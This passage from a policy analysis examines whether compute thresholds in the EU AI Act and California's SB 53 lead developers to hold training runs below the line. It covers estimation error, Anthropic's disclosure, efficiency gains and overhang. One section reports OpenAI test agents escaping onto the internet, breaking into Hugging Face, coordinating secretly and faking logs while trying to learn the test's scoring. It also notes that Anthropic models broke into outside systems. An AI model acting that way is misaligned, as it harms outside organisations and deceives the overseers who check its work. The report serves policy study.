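| 2 August to 31 December 2025 | EU upper tier | None yet, though California's governor signed SB 53 in September |
| From 1 January 2026 | EU upper tier, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | California's duties |

If developers responded to the rules, runs slightly below 10^26 should have been unusually common until January 2025, less common for the rest of that year, and unusually common again from 2026. Cheaper chips and larger budgets would not produce that pattern, so the revocation of the US order could be very useful to researchers. A cluster just below 10^25 should have appeared around August 2025 and stayed.

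Epoch's data show no cluster just below the American order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The largest model of 2023 in the dataset was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and the largest of 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25, both at half the threshold or less. The absence of a cluster is unsurprising because, by the official estimate of the reporting burden, only developers planning to exceed the threshold by less than about 3% would have had a reason to cut back.

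According to Epoch AI, Grok-3 was the first known model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. xAI released it in February 2025, within weeks of the order's revocation, but had almost certainly begun training it while the order was in force. A run of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP takes about three and a half months on 100,000 H100 chips at half of peak speed. xAI also had little to gain from cutting the run by more than three-quarters to avoid writing reports.

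Long planning times make all these comparisons less clear. A developer that released a model in mid-2025 may have chosen its size while the order still applied, and one that released a model in December 2025 may have had SB 53 in mind. EU providers knew the 10^25 figure 20 months before the duties began. They could also release a large model before the duties began instead of training a smaller one, since models released before then have two more years to comply.

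Models available only in China could be a comparison group, since Kumar and Manning note that neither the EU nor the US would apply its rules to them. If runs bunched just below 10^25 in Europe and America but not in China, the EU's rule would be a likely cause. But American export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, and a chip shortage could also make runs cluster.

### Too few models and too much error

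Even if every developer published exact figures, a test today would usually miss real bunching because too few models are near the threshold. Epoch's list has 23 models with estimates between 10^25 and 10^26. If runs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 2.3 of them should be between 1 and 1.26 × 10^25, and a similar number of unlisted models should be in the equally wide range just below 10^25, for a total of about five.

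If the threshold had no effect, all five models would fall below it by chance once in 32 tries. Any less extreme split would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If half the developers just above the threshold moved to just below it, each model would have a 75% chance of being below. All five would then be below only 24% of the time, so the test would miss the effect about three times out of four.

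To detect the same effect 80% of the time, a researcher would need about 23 models in the two ranges, which corresponds to about 115 models between 10^25 and 10^26. The GovAI medians imply only 84 models between 10^25 and 10^26 by the end of 2028, and some of those date from before the duties applied. The required number would be higher if developers left a safety margin, because some of their models would then fall below the range that the test covers.

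Many models also have no compute figure. Epoch AI had figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023. Its dataset of notable models leaves out any that never became public, and it covers smaller models less well. In May 2025 at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 met its criteria for notability. A little-known company that stopped a training run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would be easy to miss, and such companies have some of the strongest incentives to stay below the EU's threshold.

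The European Commission gets compute figures directly from AI companies, but they only have to notify it about models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It could therefore notice a shortage of models just above the threshold, but it would have to request technical documentation from companies with models just below the threshold to find a surplus there.

When a developer does not disclose enough to calculate compute directly, Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, reads off the compute that matches the new model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. Epoch tested the method by leaving out known models one at a time and estimating their compute from the rest. On average the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP,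 but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly places the model above the EU's threshold.

These errors are much larger than the range in which bunching is likely, which ends at roughly 1.2 to 1.4 times the EU's threshold, based on the cost estimates above. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero on a logarithmic scale. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP then has about a 46% chance of being estimated above 10^25. If ten developers all stopped at 9 × 10^24, only about one of the ten estimates would fall between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25, so the cluster would not be visible in the data.

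The estimates may also be biased upward. A developer that makes up for missing compute with better training techniques will have high benchmark scores for the compute it used, so an estimate based on those scores will be too high. The estimates could place the developers that do this best above the threshold even though they stayed below it.

Estimates based on better information can also depend on judgement. Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute used for GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch recorded 10^25 FLOP instead, because Inflection-2.5 outperforms Inflection-2 and Epoch assumed it used at least as much compute as Inflection-2 did. Without that assumption, the model would not have been on the list of those at or above the threshold.

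### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people overestimate how much compute it takes to train the company's models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less.

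Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same disclosure that day in a longer post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He was replying to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories pace their work partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training. Kaplan attributed the low compute totals to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). He added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it did not limit its own research.

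*클로드, 생각보다 훨씬 적은 칩으로 학습"…앤트로픽 창업자 폭로에 술렁이는 AI 업계* (진, 2026) reports that Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, called the disclosure very brave. On the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* about what the disclosure meant for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, and relayed a clarification from X that the totals include post-training and reinforcement learning. This makes the totals more comparable with California's threshold, since SB 53 counts those stages too.

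The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with more than 10^26 FLOP for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable lines of models, and probably for Opus 5.5. He thinks it probably does mean that some earlier Opus models used less than 10^26 FLOP.

According to the disclosure, most of the year's Claude models were below California's threshold, but they are evidence of bunching only if they were close to it. The phrase "considerably less" suggests that many were not close. A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP avoids SB 53's duties no better than one of 8 × 10^25, and both are above the EU's threshold. A developer that wanted only to avoid the Californian duties would have stopped a little below 10^26, leaving some room for later training.

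Claude models were already below 10^26 FLOP before California's law took effect. Epoch AI had estimated 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus, 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.4 × 10^25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.0 × 10^25 for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic released the last two in 2025, after the American order was revoked and before SB 53 was signed, when no American duties applied at 10^26.

The growth trend gives more reason for suspicion. Kumar and Manning cite a figure that training compute for leading models has grown about four to five times a year over the past decade. If Anthropic had followed that trend from Epoch's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, its training runs would have reached between 6 and 9 × 10^26 FLOP by June 2026. Most of its models used far less, so something other than the trend determined their size.

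### Explanations for the size of Claude models

Avoiding SB 53 would have spared Anthropic little work. It already does much of the same work under the EU's code of practice. If even one of its runs has exceeded 10^26, as Nesov thinks, keeping another model below the threshold would mainly spare it a transparency report.

Anthropic has also proposed a lower threshold. Since June 2026 it has called for 10^25 FLOP for developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million or annual AI research spending of at least $1 billion, according to 진. McCandlish acknowledged that this would cover more of Anthropic's models than any competitor's, because Anthropic trains more efficiently. A company that was shrinking its models to avoid the rules would be unlikely to propose a threshold that covered the smaller models too.

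Critics see a commercial motive in the request, since small companies would find the same duties harder to afford. Even if they are right, a company that can meet the duties more easily than its rivals has little reason to weaken its own models to avoid them. The request is weaker evidence about runs Anthropic planned before June 2026, because its views may have been different then.

Anthropic's own explanation is efficiency, and some of its data support this. 机器之心 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had the same pretraining loss, 0.279, but that their scores on Anthropic's internal benchmark index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Anthropic evidently improved them after pretraining. Pretraining loss later fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, but outsiders can't tell how much of that came from better methods without knowing the compute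 used for each model.

But efficiency does not fully explain why Anthropic chose runs of this size. Better methods explain how a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can be among the best in the world, but not why a developer wouldn't use the same methods in a larger run. That requires another reason, such as the cost of serving the model or a shortage of chips.

Serving costs could be such a reason. A model with half the active parameters costs about half as much to run. If the developer keeps the same number of training tokens per parameter, halving the parameters also halves the tokens and cuts training compute to a quarter. A company with many customers might therefore choose a moderately sized model to keep its prices down, which would also keep its training compute low.

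Nesov's revised estimate for the Opus 4 models uses reasoning of this kind. He had previously assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each, which the usual formula turns into

6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After the disclosure he looked for a smaller model that would still fit Anthropic's prices and likely profit margins. A model half the size would be so cheap to serve that the prices made sense only if Anthropic used its chips much less fully than he had thought. He settled on a compromise, with about 450 billion active parameters, 60 tokens for each, and somewhat lower use of the chips. The formula then gives

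6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

That is close to where a developer would stop pre-training if it wanted to stay below 10^26 and expected later stages to add as much as 30%. But Nesov chose the new figures to be consistent with the disclosure, so they are not independent evidence that Anthropic aimed for this point. His estimate fell by three-quarters after a brief statement from the company, which shows that public information had constrained it only loosely.

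Limited hardware could also keep runs below 10^26 FLOP. Cost alone did not, because Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At $25 million per 10^25 FLOP, a run of 10^26 would cost $250 million, about 2.5% of that spending. But the chips used for training also have to serve customers and run experiments. 진 describes thousands of automated experiments running in parallel at Anthropic, with existing Claude models helping to develop new ones.

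The size of a company's chip cluster and its release schedule can together determine how much compute a training run uses. In 90 days, 25,000 H100 chips at half of peak speed perform about 9.6 × 10^25 operations. A company that used a cluster of that size for three months per model would keep producing models just below the threshold in California's SB 53, even if the law had no influence on its decisions. Anthropic released new models every month or two for much of 2026, although some may have been earlier models with further training. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 was an extension of the first Fable 5 model.

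It would be easier to separate these explanations if we knew each model's total training compute and when Anthropic decided on its size. If the totals were scattered between 10^25 and 10^26, serving costs and chips would be the more likely causes. If several totals were between 7 × 10^25 and 10^26 and none were slightly above 10^26, bunching would fit better, especially if Anthropic had reduced those runs after SB 53 passed. Anthropic has not published these figures, so bunching remains possible, but it is the least likely of these explanations.

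### Estimates for the largest models

Four days before Anthropic's disclosure, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, gave a much higher figure for leading models, roughly 10^27 FLOP. He was criticising a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which he said was about 100 times lower and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

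Both statements could be true, since McCandlish was describing most of one company's models, while Sacks was describing leading models in general. Grok-3 already used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in early 2025, and at the usual rate of growth, a successor a year later would use about 2 × 10^27. Kumar and Manning expected two models above 10^27 by the end of 2026, with a range of zero to five. But 10^27 is probably too high for the typical leading model if several Claude models reached the frontier with less than 10^26.

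Nesov's guesses for Anthropic's largest models fall in between. He supposes that the first Fable 5 model used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the next, larger model will use about 1.5 × 10^27. As part of its effort to slow frontier development, Anthropic has postponed pre-training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, which Nesov takes to mean until January 2027. 机器之心 reports that the company is using the time for security and alignment research.

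Developers that train with 3 × 10^26 FLOP or more have not held those runs below California's threshold, so any bunching just below it must involve smaller models. If Nesov is right about both lines, Anthropic's models go from about 7 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP with no known model in between. A threshold at 10^26 could cause this gap, but so could a product range in which each model takes about four times as much compute to train as the one below it.

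## How efficiency gains change what a fixed threshold lets through

Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A few years earlier, developers lacked the methods to build models that good with so little compute. As methods improve, more of the models with any given level of ability fall below a fixed threshold, even if no developer is trying to avoid it.

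### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Barnett (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes better algorithms and more compute as separate ways to make AI more capable. Efficiency rises when developers find better network designs, data or ways to adjust the parameters. The online forum post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* credits Muon, a newer rule for adjusting parameters, with about a twofold gain on its own.

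Effective compute combines the two. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to reach a score that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year earlier. Its run has an effective compute of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, measured in the previous year's methods. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the most capable run that stays under a threshold T after t years has an effective compute of

E(t) = T × g^t

With g = 6, a fixed threshold allows 6 × 6 = 36 times as much effective compute after two years. The table applies the formula to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

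| Yearly gain (g) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 6 | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| 9 | 9 × 10^25 | 8.1 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^27 |

EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, so the last column estimates how much compute 2023 methods would need to match a run of that size in December 2026. Even at the lowest of these rates, that amount is well above California's threshold.

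### Estimates of the yearly gain

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that g is about 6. They first built a scale that can measure ability over many years, since most benchmarks soon become too easy. Using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, they gave each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number so that the gap between the two predicts the score. On this scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

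They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute F as follows:

capability = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the models in each family with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute, so differences within a family should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Ho and colleagues could then calculate b for other models, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by

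e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The uncertainty is large because k is estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone implies a gain of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20. The full range is 1 to 50 times a year. With a gain of 1, a fixed threshold would always allow the same amount of effective compute, while with a gain of 50 it would allow 2,500 times as much after two years.

Ho and colleagues also estimated efficiency gains using only the models with the best methods for their time, whether or not they were the most capable. They found a gain of about 9-fold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. The 9-fold figure may be better for the formula above, because the strongest model below a threshold should come from a developer with the best methods.

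A 36-fold rise in effective compute adds about 0.6 to a model's score on the Ho scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, rather than making the model 36 times as capable. By Ho et al.'s rough conversion, the improved model could complete tasks that take people about nine times as long. The frontier advanced by 0.55 a year, so a developer that never increased its compute would still have improved a little more than half as fast as the frontier.

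Earlier work found slower progress. Ho et al. (2024) estimated that the pre-training compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) describes this as the standard estimate.

MIRI's own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is an efficiency gain of 16 to 60 times per year. It includes post-training and is based on a line fitted through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also appeared, objected that the result depends heavily on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people think their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less. The MIRI estimate may describe how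 fast others catch up with a leader that used compute inefficiently, but it probably overstates how fast the best methods improve.

The rate also changes over time. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues found a similar break that month, with growth rising from 0.352 to 0.689 a year. If training compute grew 4.5 times a year throughout and k stayed at 0.168, compute contributed about 0.25 a year. The rest implies that g rose from about 1.8 before the break to about 13 after it. These figures are rough, partly because the method for finding breaks gave false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. But they show that assuming a constant g could be misleading when setting a threshold for several years.

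Kaplan, who has access to Anthropic's own figures, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of other recent models as they did for Claude, they have attributed to compute some gains that came from better methods, and g is higher than they think. For example, if their compute estimates were accurate at the start of a two-year period but twice the true figure at the end, an apparent efficiency gain of 36 times (6 times a year) would really be 72 times (about 8.5 times a year).

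Better methods depend partly on compute, because researchers need chips to test ideas. In the model from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, slower growth in compute investment therefore also slows algorithmic progress. A threshold for individual training runs doesn't necessarily have that effect, because a company can keep every model below 10^25 FLOP while using far more compute than that on research experiments, which don't count toward the EU's total.

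Some apparent efficiency gains come from compute that a model's training total does not include. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason. But the EU's total omits the compute used to train the parent model, so efficiency under its threshold could be rising faster than they measured. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the Act, but developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training.

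### Training compute and the price of a task

The price of using an AI model for a task can fall without any change in g. A developer that trains a smaller model on more tokens can charge less for each answer, but the model may be just as far below or above the threshold as a larger one would have been.

Cheaper chips also reduce prices. If a new chip performs twice as many operations per dollar, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs half as much and more companies can afford it, but the run still uses 10^25 FLOP and produces the same model. Competition between sellers can lower prices too, while a model that reasons at greater length may cost more per task even though its training compute has not changed. Price trends are therefore a poor guide to how much capability fits under a compute threshold.

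### Wider access and stronger leading models

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of falling training costs, whether from better algorithms or cheaper chips. More developers can reach a given capability (the access effect), and each developer can reach a higher capability with the same resources (the performance effect).

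If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year (g = 6), a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP this year will take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. At $10 million per 10^25 FLOP, the cost of the run falls from $100 million to $17 million and then to $2.8 million, even if chips get no cheaper. A capability that first required compute equal to California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is then within reach of a much smaller company, using less than a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

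Meanwhile, the company that made the first model can apply the new methods to its own larger runs. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect that the largest investors in compute will usually reach new capabilities first and keep their lead as those capabilities spread. A high threshold can therefore still cover the developers most likely to discover a new danger, but it becomes less useful for finding everyone who can reproduce that danger later.

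Growth in compute has the opposite effect, pushing more runs above any fixed threshold. So the EU's threshold can cover more models each year, including some that are no longer especially capable, while missing models that would have led the field when negotiators chose it.

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparing a model with the most advanced ones. If leading developers increase their compute 4.5 times a year and efficiency rises sixfold over the same period, their effective compute grows 27 times a year. A developer that stays at 10^25 FLOP gains only the factor of six, so its models improve but fall further behind the frontier. Under the Act's relative standard, the case for placing them in the upper tier weakens over time. But a model's ability to break into computer systems is no less dangerous when other models are better at it.

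In the discussion under backslashN's post, Nesov guesses that pre-training methods developed since Anthropic's first Fable 5 model are equivalent to about three times as much compute. He puts that model at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so a developer with those methods could match it with 10^26 FLOP, right at California's threshold. Matching the later Fable 5.2 would take more. The dangerous capabilities of the strongest models may therefore still require runs of at least 10^26 FLOP, though perhaps not for long.

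backslashN is concerned about Plan A, a proposal for an international agreement that would publish advances in algorithms. Its supporters reasoned that this would be safe because every cluster large enough to use the advances would be under monitoring. If developers can train frontier models with much less compute than the plan assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters might be enough. A commenter adds that secret projects would be easier too, so a pause in development could not last as long.

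### Improvements that help large runs more

The formula for E(t) assumes that a new method is equally useful in training runs of every size. But many improvements are scale-dependent: they help large runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might have the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP, but by 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

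One efficiency gain came around 2017 and 2018, when transformers, the design behind today's language models, replaced LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, drawing largely on work by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), reports that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. It also suggests that another improvement, a better balance between model size and data, went unnoticed until 2022 partly because it mattered little before training runs became very large.

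A developer that stays under a threshold would miss part of the benefit from efficiency improvements that help more at larger scales. If the gain in Davidson's example kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about 6.7 times at 10^27 FLOP, compared with only 4 times at 10^25. Some future methods might not help at all below 10^26 FLOP. The most capable run under a threshold would then improve more slowly than estimates based on ever-larger frontier models suggest.

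Davidson shows how comparing training runs of different sizes can overstate the efficiency gain at constant compute. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, the new methods appear to be about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tested the new methods in a run of 10^25 FLOP, and the old methods needed only 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, the gain at constant compute would be 2.5 times. The lower number is the right one for a developer held at 10^25 FLOP. Over two years, a gain of 2.5 times a year multiplies effective compute by about 6, compared with about 11 at the higher rate.

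Davidson is asking whether AI could rapidly improve its own software without more chips. He thinks this bias is probably small because companies likely measure their progress every few months, and compute does not grow much in that time. His reasoning applies less to public estimates, which compare models released years apart. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that progress might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they had too little data to test this.

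Developers can also benefit from many scale-dependent methods while staying below the thresholds. A method that becomes useful at 10^24 FLOP works in a run just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. These developers forgo only the additional benefit of using the methods in larger runs, so scale dependence slows progress more under the EU's threshold than under California's, which is higher.

Large gains are possible in smaller runs as well. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares three families of models on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. Google DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with about a tenth of the compute. Gopher used no obvious new algorithm and had an older, less efficient balance of model size and data. Evidently, one developer can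 be far more efficient than another at the same scale. The difference may not hold for abilities this benchmark doesn't test, but better data and careful training may let some developers get much more from a run below 10^25 than the average trend implies.

The scale dependence of efficiency gains also weakens the incentive to stay under a threshold, because a developer that cuts its compute loses some of the benefit of its methods too.

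### The Hugging Face break-in

A law with a compute threshold can miss dangerous behaviour for reasons other than efficiency gains. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reports that around 1,200 agents found a secret message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs. METR, which investigated the incident, concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, and SB 53 did not require it to report anything to the state.

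At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He meant the kind of incident, not the amount of training compute. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". An earlier California State Assembly committee analysis likewise described the reporting system as a way to track "severe or high-risk events".

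SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, stealing or tampering with a model's parameters and losing control of a model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The break-in is not known to have done any of these things.

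The remaining kind is a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The OpenAI case comes closest to this kind because of the faked logs. But the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. One could argue that a test of hacking skills was not designed to make agents deceive OpenAI. The state evidently did not think the incident qualified.

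OpenAI's response suggests a different explanation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state to extend the law to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. OpenAI wants developers to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would fill two gaps by covering models before release and not requiring that anyone be hurt.

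California's *SB 53* probably did not exempt the agents just because they were unreleased. It defines a frontier model by its training compute, whether or not the developer has released it, and also provides for summaries of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models. But release triggers the transparency report, so the public may know little about a model during testing. If the agents had caused a death during testing, the loss-of-control rule could still have applied.

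There is little sign that the compute threshold kept the break-in from being reportable under SB 53. No training total is publicly known for the two models involved, so they could have been below 10^26 FLOP, but the officials did not give that explanation. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and that bill also had a threshold of 10^26. If Wiener is right, the bills differed in what they required of developers and what they counted as an incident, and a lower compute threshold in SB 53 would not have made the break-in reportable.

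California's later proposals mostly address those other gaps. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the recommendations of a state review published in November, including broader incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. The review also recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, so whether a developer had crossed a compute threshold would matter less.

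Compute may matter more for other incidents. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside systems, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those cases either. All four kinds of critical safety incident concern frontier models, so if one of the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP was involved, the reporting rules would not have applied however much harm the incident did. As efficiency improves, more models with these hacking skills will be trained with less than 10^26 FLOP and fall outside the rules.

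## Whether staying under a threshold stores up capability for later

A developer that shrinks a training run to stay below a threshold gets a weaker model than it could have built. The missing capability is latent if the developer still has the chips and the money to build the stronger model later, for example after lawmakers repeal the rule. Some people worry that latent capability could build up for years and then emerge all at once. This worry comes from an older debate about pausing AI, in which the proposed limits were much stricter than any compute threshold now in force.

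### Kinds of overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused means, such as chips or methods, that would allow a rapid rise in capability once a constraint disappears. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it by how much leading developers could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. The post suggests measuring it in factors of ten in training compute, so a developer that trains with 10^25 FLOP but could use 10^27 would have an overhang of two.

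People use the word "overhang" for several different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about hardware overhang in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If the last missing piece of a powerful AI is an algorithm, the world may already have enough chips to run many copies of the AI as soon as someone finds the algorithm. A commenter on the AI Impacts post estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but can run it on about eight, so the training chips could run more than 1,000 copies.

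Methods can also go unused for a time. In the discussion under backslashN's post, Nesov guesses that Anthropic trained its first Fable 5 model before it had pre-training methods that are worth about a threefold increase in compute. If so, Anthropic has an overhang of methods until it uses them in a run at least as large as that model's.

A trained model can have abilities that tests do not reveal. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows that AI agents solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more compute before stopping. Users can get this extra capability by paying for more computation, without training a new model.

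A developer that trains with 10^25 FLOP when it would have preferred 1.7 × 10^25 has not built the larger model, so no prompt or longer answer can bring out that model's abilities. To get them, the developer has to do another training run or find better methods.

### The argument about pausing AI

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave compute overhang as a reason to develop artificial general intelligence sooner. The forum post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quotes his view that this would probably mean "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". Takeoff is the step from the first such system to much more powerful ones. Altman reasoned that developers could not move through this step quickly if they reached it while chips were still scarce.

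Critics pointed out that Altman then tried to get many more chips made. On the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* calls his argument an excuse. It also doubts that scarce chips would keep progress gradual, because an AI that needed a large share of the world's chips might be clever enough to design better algorithms and chips. Those could soon lead to a thousand AIs that are smarter than people and think thousands of times faster.

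That same year, thousands of AI scientists and others signed an open letter asking companies to pause for six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* surveys the debate that followed and sets out the overhang objection. A pause might slow algorithms a little, but chips would keep improving. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use the better chips, and six months of progress would arrive at once. Gradual progress seems safer because people can find and fix problems in simpler systems first.

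Belrose quantifies the objection in *AI pause will likely backfire*. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, it rises 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Belrose notes that the size of the jump depends on how fast governments lift the pause, but doubts they would manage a careful phase-out. Matthew Barnett writes in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that capabilities could jump "almost overnight", and that the jump would be larger after a longer pause.

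The main reply is that a pause would also slow the growth of the inputs that are supposed to accumulate. *Against argument from overhang risk* lists chip research, chip production, AI research, supporting infrastructure and the number of people entering the field. All would grow more slowly during a pause because they depend partly on demand from AI developers. Many steps also have to happen in order, so developers could not catch up immediately even with plenty of money.

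One commenter disagreed and estimated how much larger a run could be after a three-year pause. Three generations of chips, each four times better than the last, would give 64 times as much compute for the same money. Better algorithms would supply another factor of 64. If companies also doubled their spending every year, that would add a factor of eight:

64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768

This is too high for a limit that applies only to the largest runs. Developers could use the better algorithms in smaller runs straight away, so users would get that 64-fold gain during the pause rather than when it ends. Leaving out the gain reduces the result to 512. At Belrose's rate, chips would improve only about 2.3-fold in three years, which reduces it further to about 18.

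Another commenter argued that the reply works only for a thorough pause. If governments stopped only the largest runs, the commenter said, other research would continue, companies would still buy chips to serve existing models, and about 90% of the overhang problem would remain. Compute thresholds don't restrict those activities, so the claim that every input would weaken doesn't help much in judging thresholds.

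History has few examples of overhang, in which a technology catches up rapidly after an outside interruption to its progress. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for this pattern. The closest match was the land speed record, which did not change from 1939 to 1947 and rose little until 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Jet-powered cars then broke the record repeatedly for two years but did not quite return it to its earlier trend.

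Fibre-optic cables match the expected pattern better, but the delay was technical, because the next design needed three changes at once. The forum discussion *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* includes the US navy between the world wars as another partial case. But a navy's size depends mostly on how much a country wants to spend on it, so this case provides little evidence about technology.

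These cases are weak evidence about AI because few people spent much money on land speed records, whereas AI companies would have strong commercial reasons to use any reserve quickly. Still, the search shows that catching up fully after an interruption is at least uncommon.

### The argument applied to thresholds

For a compute threshold to store up capability that later emerges in a jump, four things have to be true:

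1. Developers use less training compute than they would without the threshold.
2. They keep the means to use more.
3. They can turn those means into a better model quickly.
4. They do so suddenly, and enough of them do it together to matter.

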